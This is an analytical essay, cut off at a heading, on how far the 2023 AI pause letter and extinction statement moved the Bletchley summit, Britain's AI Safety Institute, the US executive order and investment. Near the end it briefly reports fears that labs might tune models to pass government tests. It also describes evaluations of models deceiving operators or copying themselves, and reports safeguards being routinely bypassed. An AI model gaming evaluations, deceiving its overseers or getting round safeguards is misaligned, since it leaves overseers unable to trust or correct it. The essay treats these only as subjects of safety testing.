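# Effects of the 2023 AI extinction-risk statements on government agendas and on investment

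## The two statements and the question of their effect

In spring 2023, two non-profit organisations published warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) that reached front pages and government ministers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and usually called the pause letter, called for AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. On 30 May, several hundred people signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, usually called the extinction statement, a single sentence that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

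No company paused, but by early November Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and both governments had announced safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. Investment in AI kept growing throughout. People still dispute how much of this the two texts caused.

The dispute concerns two outcomes that can change independently, government agendas and investment. A government's agenda is the set of issues to which ministers, officials and legislators give time, staff and formal decisions. Investment is the money that goes into building AI: venture funding, companies' own spending on data centres and chips, and public subsidy. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, trace the notion of an agenda to press research by Maxwell McCombs and Donald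 Shaw, who found that news coverage influences which issues people think about more than which conclusions they reach. A warning might affect a government in the same way, leading ministers to consider extinction risk without determining what they do about it. An investor could conclude from the same warning that AI must be very powerful.

### What each text asked for

The pause letter called on "all AI labs" to pause immediately, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the model that the American company OpenAI had released about a week earlier. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Meanwhile, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors, strict enough that any system following them would be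 "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute did not ask for a halt to AI research in general.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" is vague, so the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) proposed training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) as a rough measure of power. A pause could then cover training runs above some threshold, though the FAQs did not name one.

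Below the demand for a pause sits a longer list of policies, which got much less notice. Developers were to work with policymakers on:

- new regulatory authorities for AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing power
- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm
- public money for safety research
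- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

The institute formally addressed this list to developers and directly asked governments only for the fallback moratorium. But the list was in substance a programme for legislators, and on 12 April the institute published a policy paper to accompany it. A government could ignore the pause and still take up the tracking of computing power, so the absence of a pause does not show that the letter had no effect on policy.

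The extinction statement reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", followed by a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. It specifies no measure, no deadline and nobody who should act. These omissions were deliberate. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Fortune that a longer text can bury its message and that "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). He hoped that others would work out the policies. In the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he went slightly further, saying that it was not too early to put guardrails in place and set up institutions, but he did not describe them.

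The organisers openly wanted to change what people could say, an aim close to the textbook sense of agenda-setting. In the preamble, they said they wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted the same day, they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of views that people can hold in public without seeming eccentric.

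### Who signed, and why

The institute's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. When Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, it had more than 1,100 names, among them Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the image-generation company Stability AI. The letter had spread on social media before its embargo ended, and some people maliciously added names that did not belong on the early list. The institute now counts 31,810 signatures.

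The heads of the leading labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. Other signatories of the statement included Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern AI research who had just left Google, as well as a serving US congressman (Ted Lieu), a former president of Estonia and several professors at Chinese universities. Goudarzi (2023) put the number of signatories on the first day at more than 350. The list did not include Musk, Wozniak or anyone from Meta. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both texts.

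Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Meyer pointed out that a 22-word sentence hardly has more, and suspected that the lack of detail attracted the executives because they could talk up the power of their technology without limiting their own options. This columnist's guess about motive fits the pattern of who signed what, but so does Hendrycks's explanation that omitting details removes reasons to refuse.

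The evidence about motive is better for the pause letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory at MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and held 21 interviews, mostly in April and early May 2023. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

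These signatories wanted the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave developers "some cover to companies for being cautious". Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, looked to regulators: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Many wanted the public to notice. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, would be content if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed rules "even if the moratorium failed". Only a few shared the letter's concern with human extinction. Most worried more about misinformation, lost jobs, fraud and the concentration of power in a few companies. In a short version for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that many "neither anticipated nor advocated for a pause".

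The sample is small and self-selected, and it leans towards MIT, where the institute's president, Max Tegmark, is a professor. Its strength is that respondents gave their reasons within weeks of signing, before anyone could know how things would turn out. In a September interview, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people "feel safe having the conversation". In a statement to a Senate forum, the Future of Life Institute gave the more literal purpose of letting institutions and safety tools catch up with the technology. Tegmark was speaking after six months without a pause, so he could have been revising his aim to fit the outcome, but the students' respondents had already said much the same. Their reasons do not show that the letter worked, but they suggest that government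 attention is a fairer test of it than the labs' conduct. Struckman and Kupiec did not record slowing investment among the motives.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chatbot that more than 100 million people are using by January, according to Murray (2023).
- **14 March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **22 March:** The date printed on the pause letter.
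- **29 March:** Newspapers report the pause letter; the British government publishes a white paper favouring light regulation of AI.
- **24 April:** Britain announces a £100 million taskforce on large AI models.
- **4 May:** Vice President Harris meets the heads of four AI companies at the White House.
- **16 May:** Altman testifies before a Senate subcommittee.
- **30 May:** The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
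- **7 June:** Britain announces that it will host a summit on AI safety.
- **21 July:** Seven AI companies give the White House voluntary safety commitments.
- **30 October:** President Biden signs the executive order.
- **1–2 November:** Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park.

### Why cause is hard to establish

GPT-4 came out eight days before the date on the pause letter and fifteen days before the press covered it. A government that called a meeting in April or May may have been reacting to the product, the warning or both, and its officials might not be able to say which. Products and warnings both reached national leaders. Aides demonstrated ChatGPT to President Biden, and Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, responded publicly to the extinction statement within days.

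The statements' effect is also hard to isolate because the pause letter was itself partly a reaction to new AI products. It called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and its footnotes cite two papers about that model. If new products prompt both warnings and official action, the action will tend to come after the warnings even where the warnings had no effect.

The effect of the two statements is the difference between what happened in 2023 and what would have happened if nobody had signed or published them. Without them, the same AI products, including ChatGPT, would still have existed, and most of the same experts would still have been worried. Hinton would still have left Google and given interviews about the danger. The difference might be small. Reiner ran into the same problem when he talked to Struckman and Kupiec about the labs. He believed that the labs had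 slowed down, but said "it's impossible to know whether they would've rushed even faster" without the letter.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI in April 2018, so the idea of Britain as host did not depend on either statement. But that proposal does not explain the subject of the 2023 summit, which departed from earlier British policy. Until 2022, that policy dealt mostly with bias, opaque decisions and jobs. The national strategy of 2021 left catastrophic dangers to a section near the end, and in July 2022 the government, which planned to regulate the uses of AI, told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Sixteen months later, it was hosting a meeting about the dangers of the most advanced models.

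The organisers' claims of influence need the same care. In its answers of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute said that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had already used the letter to urge member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. Even if that is true, those states had adopted the principles in 2021, so on this evidence the letter at most sped up work already on the agenda.

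The extinction statement poses a slightly different problem. No major model came out that week, but the White House meeting and the Senate hearing had already taken place, so the statement cannot have caused either of them, and the executives who signed it knew that governments were paying attention. The date also makes any effect on investment very hard to isolate, because the market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reached a trillion dollars that same day, after a rally that was already under way.

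### Four rival accounts

Four explanations recur in the arguments over 2023. They lead to different expectations.

| Account | Government agendas | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings moved governments but not money | Officials cite the warnings, change plans soon after them and take up severe risks | Spending stays on the path it was already following |
| The warnings advertised AI and drew money | Governments compete to build AI as well as to control it | Funding and share prices rise after the warnings by more than new products can explain |
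| The products moved both, and the warnings added little | Attention rises with ChatGPT and GPT-4, before the warnings, and in countries where the warnings had little reach | Funding follows users, sales and new models |
| The warnings changed which risks governments discussed, to the companies' advantage | Extinction crowds out bias, jobs and market power; rules stay light or voluntary | Spending meets few legal limits, and the leading companies gain most |

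The organisers themselves held roughly the view that the warnings influenced governments but not investment. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, written on the letter's first anniversary as the institute's executive director, set a "flurry of regulatory activity" beside the companies' "vast investments" in infrastructure. He said that the laws and summits followed the letter, but not that it caused them. Tegmark was less careful in September 2023, crediting the letter with opening the way to Senate hearings. By then Aguirre had also shifted his hopes from the labs to governments. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), he called the British process the best bet for slowing AI down. Supporting this account would require officials or documents that tie a particular decision to one of the texts.

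Critics who see the warnings as advertising turn the organisers' argument around: makers who say that their product could end humanity are also saying that it is immensely capable. The June 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete over AI, which "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The institute had answered an earlier form of this charge in March, saying that the systems were already competitive with people at many tasks and that, if this was true, saying so was not hype. That is a fair answer to the charge of hype, but it does not address the effect on investment, because a true warning can attract investors just as well as a false one. Testing whether these warnings did so requires evidence on dates and prices, and the editorial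 gave no figures for its claim.

Britain offers the most obvious support for the view that AI products, rather than the statements, had most of the effect. Ritchie and colleagues write that the arrival of ChatGPT spurred concern that light-touch regulation might not be enough, and they present the summit and the safety institute as the government's response. Ministers could try ChatGPT for themselves and did not need an open letter to learn about it. This view easily explains why both attention and investment grew, but it explains less well why extinction became a subject of concern. Someone who tries ChatGPT might worry about homework, jobs or invented facts, but would need a further argument to worry about extinction.

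Those who think the warnings served the companies object to that choice of subject. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that the pause letter's attention to hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". The Nature editors added that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The charge that the warnings served the companies fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter, which called for liability and new regulators and was not signed by the heads of the leading labs. The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, and the historian Matthew Connelly replied to the editors in July in *Nature and the Machines*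 (Price and Connelly, 2023). They noted that existential risk was now being discussed in the White House and 10 Downing Street, and they disagreed with critics who wanted to push the question aside.

Attention to one kind of risk may not reduce attention to another. Bruinsma and colleagues read 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023 and found growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, in a country where Tegmark is a familiar figure in the press. But academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians only 14, so they are weak evidence of what governments were discussing.

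Several of these accounts could be partly true. The products may explain why governments turned to AI in 2023 at all, and the warnings may explain why some of them talked about catastrophe when they did. Rising investment is weak evidence for any of the four accounts because it is consistent with all of them. Only the advertising account requires a jump in investment that follows the warnings themselves. The organisers and their harshest critics expect the same shift in what governments discussed, but they disagree about whether the resulting rules placed any burden on the companies.

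## How Britain came to hold the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 British ministers were promising light regulation of AI, and by November they were hosting a summit on catastrophic risk. If the warnings influenced any government, it was most likely Britain's. Ministers published dated press notes and speeches, and several of the people involved have since talked to journalists, so it is possible to examine each step by which the warnings may have led to the summit, a method political scientists call process tracing. The extinction statement of 30 May could not have influenced earlier decisions unless ministers had seen the text in advance, and the evidence conflicts on whether they had.

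### A light-touch policy that already mentioned existential risk

The UK government (2023) published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, the day newspapers reported the pause letter. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised a "common-sense, outcomes-oriented approach". Existing regulators would handle AI in their own sectors, and Britain would not create a new AI regulator.

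The white paper also proposed a central team to watch for risks across the whole economy. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) welcomed the news that this team would look at "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. The white paper mentioned these risks only in passing, as an example of an unlikely danger. But officials must have written that passage before the pause letter reached the press, so at least one of them had thought of the risk without being prompted by the letter.

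*The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), an investigation for the New Statesman, describes what ministers were hearing in private. Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, arrived in Downing Street in 2022. He told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently visited the White House to warn that they did not fully understand their own models. De Zoete then arranged the same briefing for the British government. Shortly after the launch of ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton told a Cabinet Office minister, Alex Burghart, that superintelligence carried huge risks. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake of the prime minister's own voice. Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, though Dunn does not give the month.

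Most of Dunn's interviewees were anonymous and were recalling events from three years earlier, so the exact order is uncertain. If their accounts are roughly right, the heads of the labs were privately warning the British government well before they signed any public statement.

### The taskforce

On 24 April the government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. (Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are large models that developers train on huge amounts of data and adapt to many uses.) The government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, made the taskforce responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability" in this kind of AI. The money came on top of £900 million for computing power in the March budget. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), describes a plan to develop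 British models that could rival ChatGPT and to build "sovereign" national capabilities for use in areas such as health care and education.

The extinction statement cannot have prompted this funding, because it came out five weeks later. The pause letter had been public for almost four weeks, so the dates do not rule out its influence. But a plan to build new rivals to ChatGPT is close to the opposite of what the letter asked for.

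Even so, safety was part of the taskforce's plan from the start. Business Connect, a trade magazine, carried a statement from the launch that "the greatest capability we can develop" lay in making AI systems safe and reliable. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, advised ministers until they found a chair for the taskforce. In a later profile, TIME credited Clifford with helping to design it that spring, on the model of the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines.

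The taskforce kept its funding, but its purpose changed. A minister told the UK Parliament that the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. "Frontier AI" was the usual term for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. By November, ministers were describing the taskforce as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI and were no longer talking about a sovereign rival to ChatGPT.

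### A call for a summit from Brussels

The most direct political answer to the Future of Life Institute's pause letter came from outside Britain. Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023), all working on the EU's AI Act, published an open letter in response. MLex's *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems* (2023) dates it to 17 April. The members wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They accepted what they called its core message, "the need for significant political attention", and asked Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene "a high-level global Summit on Artificial Intelligence".

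It is true, as often claimed, that legislators who named the pause letter were asking for a world summit within three weeks of the press coverage. But the first prompt they cited was the arrival of powerful AI that anyone could use, which they said had made them "pause and reflect", and they mentioned the letter after that. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading work on the AI Act, told Fox News that the demand for a pause was "unnecessarily alarmist".

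No document or witness has put on record a link between this letter and the Bletchley summit. The twelve wrote to Brussels and Washington, and Sunak was not among the leaders they addressed. When Britain announced its own summit in June, officials listed the international talks it would build on, at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, but did not list the European letter. Perhaps someone in London had read it and liked the idea.

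### What Sunak asked on 24 May

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met Sunak at Downing Street on 24 May. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement issued the same day, records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". That phrase was in the statement from the start. Reuters repeated it in a report published the next morning as Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023), and by 25 May readers of an online forum were discussing it under the heading *Rishi Sunak mentions "existential threats" in talk with OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic CEOs* (2023). One of them correctly pointed out that the words came from the joint statement and were not a quotation from Sunak.

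TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gave a fuller account twenty months later. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told the magazine that Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to the risks. He wanted to know why they had signed a worrying declaration that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. According to TIME, he also invited them to a summit Britain was planning for November, and got each of them to promise the government access to new models before release.

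The declaration in this story must be the extinction statement, since none of the three had signed the pause letter. But that statement came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. TIME's sources almost certainly meant this meeting, because the magazine places it a month after the taskforce began and about three weeks before Sunak's speech on 12 June. Some part of the account must therefore be wrong.

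Sunak may have known about the statement in advance. A reader commenting on the announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, complained that no new names had appeared since at least a day before it. That dates the list only to 29 May, but the organisers had to collect signatures before publishing, and getting several hundred from eminent people takes longer than an afternoon. The three lab heads could easily have signed by 24 May. Sunak's advisers were also close enough to the labs to hear of the statement. De Zoete had worked with Altman, and Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading firms. If so, the text reached the prime minister privately before any newspaper printed it, and the publicity on 30 May was not what first caught his attention. However, no witness has mentioned an advance copy, which weakens this explanation.

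Alternatively, the sources may have conflated two conversations. *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*, in The Independent, reports that Sunak shared a stage with Hassabis at London Tech Week on 12 June and took a question about existential risk. This could easily be confused with what was said in the cabinet room. On this reading, the statement came first and Sunak pressed its signatories about it afterwards, which would give the statement a larger role. It might even have helped him get the promise of access to models. The joint note of 24 May mentions neither such access nor a summit, and TIME's profile of Clifford dates the access deals to June. However, Sunak shared the stage with only one of the three, and officials mentioned only the May meeting when Britain announced the summit on 7 June.

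The third possibility is faulty memory. Sunak raised existential risk on 24 May, as the note confirms. Six days later his three guests became widely known as signatories of a statement on that subject, and by 2025 two people associated his question with the statement. This explanation requires the fewest assumptions, since it needs neither a leaked text nor an unrecorded meeting, and it is probably correct. It also gives the statement the smallest role, because Sunak would have been worried about extinction without it.

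The joint note shows that the prime minister and the heads of three leading labs were discussing existential threats six days before the extinction statement was public. The pause letter had been out for two months by then and may have contributed, as may the private briefings, but the note contains no evidence that would separate their effects.

The same doubt applies to TIME's report of the invitation. If Sunak did invite the three men to a summit on 24 May, Britain had planned it before the statement appeared. But the people who remembered the invitation also remembered a declaration that nobody had yet published, so it would be unwise to rely on their memory of the invitation.

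### From the statement to the summit announcement

Sunak immediately shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". He told broadcasters that people would be concerned by reports of an existential risk and that he wanted them to be reassured, according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He added that he had met the chief executives "last week" to discuss guardrails, which is further evidence that the meeting preceded the statement.

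Sunak's reassurance committed him to nothing. On 31 May, Hayward (2023) still described the government as "keenly light touch" in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*. Britain announced the summit on 7 June.

The UK government announced the summit on AI safety in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), writing near the top that "last week dozens of leading experts warned" that AI could endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons might. This reference to a warning published eight days earlier is the firmest link between either text and a British decision. In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote on the day of the announcement that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action, and that he was shifting position quickly.

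Sanchez-Graells was right to say "seem", because he was judging from the sequence of public events, which has another possible explanation. Sunak was due in Washington on 7 June to see President Biden, a trip he had already mentioned when he first responded to the statement. A White House visit is a natural occasion for a prime minister to announce an international summit, so Sunak's travel schedule may explain the date of the announcement better than the Center for AI Safety's statement does. Officials also gave other grounds in the same press release, including the talks with G7 leaders at Hiroshima in May and the meeting with the lab heads.

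The table sets the government's position before the statement against its position afterwards.

| Matter | Before 30 May 2023 | After 30 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce | £100 million to build and adopt British AI, with safety as one aim | Same money, now mainly for testing frontier models |
| Existential risk | An example in the white paper; a topic in private briefings and on 24 May | A stated reason for the summit and the institute |
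| International role | Officials call Britain "well placed to lead" the discussion | A summit that Britain hosts |
| New law on AI | None planned | None planned |

The first three rows show a change of emphasis in a direction the government had already taken, and the last row shows no change. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks, responded to the white paper in *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023). It correctly observed that concern about "societal-scale risks" had grown since March. Ministers expressed that concern through a conference and a testing team.

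The government then made the extinction statement part of its own case. At London Tech Week on 12 June, Sunak said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about risks up to and including the most extreme. On 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) read the statement aloud in full. He argued that because so many of the biggest AI developers were giving this warning themselves, leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act". He then announced the AI Safety Institute.

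This connection is very explicit, but it is limited evidence of cause. When Sunak spoke in October, the summit was a week away and the taskforce had been hiring for months, so he may have found the statement useful only after making his decisions. He also hedged, telling listeners not to lose sleep over the risk and saying that some experts thought it would never happen. The speech does establish that the signatures mattered to him, because he emphasized that the warning came from the people building AI. The public could see that from the signed statement, but not from a private briefing.

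Donelan and a fellow cabinet member gave different reasons for the institute within a few weeks of each other. In her foreword to its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and mentioned neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement.

### Signatories in the government's service

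After the summit announcement, the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to chair the taskforce. A few months earlier he had signed the pause letter, which publicly asked for a halt to training the largest models. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he said he was honoured to take on the mission in the lead-up to the summit. He stayed on as chair when the taskforce became the institute, the state body that tested those models.

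Yoshua Bengio, who signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, agreed at Bletchley to chair an international scientific report on AI risks. Hassabis, who signed the extinction statement, was a government adviser on AI when he appeared beside Sunak in June. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the pause letter, gave Sunak a public interview around the time of the summit. Although admiring in tone, the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called the interview a "silly decision" on Sunak's part.

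This overlap is weak evidence that the letter influenced the appointments. Hogarth would have held the same views had he never signed, and ministers had reasons to want a well-connected investor for the job. Bengio was one of the most honoured researchers in the field long before 2023. The appointments do show that the government was willing to put people who shared the signatories' worry in charge, which matters a good deal for what the taskforce went on to do. But that willingness would count as an effect of the letter only if ministers had found or trusted Hogarth because he signed it, and nobody has said so publicly.

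### Britain's other reasons

Britain wanted a leading role in AI before anyone urged it to address the risk of extinction. In the June announcement, officials wrote that leaving the EU "allows us to act more quickly and agilely", and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened offices in London the month before. Fortune (2023) reported in October that the summit was part of Sunak's effort to put the country at the forefront of AI and to inform the rules that others would adopt. Sanchez-Graells thought Sunak was pitching Britain as the ideal hub for AI regulation but seemed to have had limited success with the Americans.

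Dunn argues, less flatteringly, that Sunak "had no choice" but to seek a role convening discussions, because Google had bought DeepMind, Britain's one globally significant AI company, in 2014, and Britain had no leading models of its own. Safety was a good subject for those discussions, since the United States and China were competing over nearly everything else in AI.

The government was open about its economic motives. Sunak told the Royal Society in October that leading on safe AI would bring Britain more jobs and investment, and he promoted almost a billion pounds of spending on a supercomputer in the same speech. Clifford, by then Sunak's representative for the summit, wrote just before it that Britain's lead in safety was already attracting talent and investment from the top AI companies. Sunak may also have had personal ambitions. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit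 gamble paid off* took the effort put into two days of meetings as a sign that he was thinking partly about his legacy. It also mentioned speculation that he might one day work in Silicon Valley, which the institute more or less conceded was gossip.

These motives explain why Britain wanted to host a summit better than they explain why the topic was loss of control and mass-casualty weapons. A summit on AI and growth would have served a post-Brexit government just as well and annoyed fewer companies. The most likely explanation for the topic is the labs' direct access to Downing Street. Sunak had heard the warnings first-hand from Altman and Hassabis, so he would have learned little from a published sentence. Not all of the industry wanted the subject raised. One former official remembers Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, protesting to the government, "You’re putting people off AI."

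The labs' access to Sunak makes it harder to judge how much the extinction statement mattered, because the executives who briefed him also signed it. Without the statement, he would still have had those briefings, along with de Zoete, Clifford and the taskforce, and Britain would probably have started some kind of AI safety initiative in 2023. It is less clear that Sunak would have put human extinction in the middle of a prime-ministerial speech without several hundred signatories to cite.

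### What the summit bound anyone to do

Representatives of 28 countries met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November with company executives, academics and campaigners. Every country present, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which was not legally binding. A draft reported by Fortune two weeks before the summit had warned that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The Bletchley Declaration and the safety of frontier AI*, the countries agreed to support scientific research into AI safety so that people everywhere could share the benefits. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called the declaration the first international statement about the nature of AI's risks.

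Beyond the Declaration, Sunak had three things to report:

- Countries would nominate experts for Bengio's report, which was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.
- South Korea and France would host further summits.
- "Like-minded governments" and AI companies would work together to test new models before release.

The third came closest to constraining companies. Nine companies agreed to it, according to TIME's profile of Clifford, who led the negotiations. The promise was voluntary, and Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found it light on detail. None of the nine committed to delaying a model if the tests went badly.

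Sunak said openly at the end of the summit that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary one day but that for now it was better to move quickly without laws, according to Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). A week earlier he had made it "a point of principle" that Britain would not rush to regulate, and had asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. The Institute for Government (2023) warned that if America and the EU agreed on stricter rules, a Britain that regulated lightly at home could have little influence over those rules.

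The summit produced only part of what the pause letter had called for: a weak form of outside auditing, but no new regulators and no legal liability. It came closer to meeting the vaguer aim of the extinction statement, because the United States and China both signed its declaration, which went some way towards making the risk a global priority, at least on paper.

### The safety institute and its access to models

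The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on the summit's second day, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, and announced a partnership with the American institute that Washington was setting up at the same time. Ministers gave the new body a wide field. Its first tests were to cover four areas:

- help that a model might give to people planning cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons
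- harm to society, including bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
- the strength of a model's own safeguards
- loss of control, such as a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The institute's remit still covered the older concerns as well as extinction, though three of its four areas lean towards security and catastrophe.

The institute's powers were much narrower than its remit. The founding paper says that it "is not a regulator" and will neither take responsibility for decisions to release a model nor declare any system safe. Companies would share information with it "on a voluntary basis".

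The extent of access to the labs' models had been in dispute since June, when Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access". Officials had negotiated that wording with the labs without settling what it meant, according to TIME's 2025 account. The officials first asked for the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without its maker and study its inner workings. The labs refused outright, because weights are their most valuable property and giving them to one government would invite the same demand from others. The officials realised that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

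If government testers worked on a company's own computers, its staff could see which dangers they were probing, and some researchers feared that the company might then adjust the model to pass. As a compromise, the labs agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. The testers used substitutes instead. To learn whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, they asked it for detailed help with a harmless one. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, reasoned that a model able to help with the harmless virus could also help with the dangerous one.

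On these terms the institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two people told TIME that the Gemini test had found no significant new risks. In joint tests with its American counterpart on a version of Claude, the institute found that users could "routinely" get around the model's safeguards. Before 2023 only the companies could run such tests on unreleased models, and Britain was the first country to get such access.

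Less is known about what the companies did with the results. Citing security and intellectual property, the institute often did not disclose its findings or whether a company had acted on them. Irving told TIME that the tests could reveal dangers but could not rule them out, and that the institute had to stay on good terms with the labs because "you're in a purely voluntary regime". He left open the possibility of asking for the weights again. The institute, known as AISI, has continued testing under a later government and a new name. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks.

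## How the US executive order came about

When President Biden's aides described the origins of his executive order on AI to several reporters in 2023, they mentioned ChatGPT, faked voices, the country's failure to regulate social media and the president's own curiosity. They credited neither the extinction statement, which Rishi Sunak read aloud when he announced Britain's safety institute, nor the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Still, some of the order's clauses are close to what the institute had called for in March, and a signatory of the letter had briefed the official in charge of the order.

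### AI policy before ChatGPT

The White House had an AI policy before either statement appeared, and it was mainly about discrimination. In October 2022 it published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a 73-page document setting out principles on matters such as algorithms that unfairly decide who gets credit. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In February Biden told federal agencies to root out bias in the AI they used. He cited all three documents in the October 2023 order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

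AI was not an urgent concern early in the Biden administration. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work on the order, wrote out a list of technology problems for a colleague in that period, and AI was the last item, according to Politico's profile of him, *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. The profile also helps explain why Biden acted by executive order. After a privacy bill failed in Congress in 2022, the White House expected to make technology policy with the president's own powers.

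Diamond reported in *From ChatGPT to executive orders* (CNN, June 2023) that people who had advised the White House on AI thought it was paying the subject too little attention after the Blueprint, but agreed by the time he spoke to them that this had changed.

### The demonstration and the briefing

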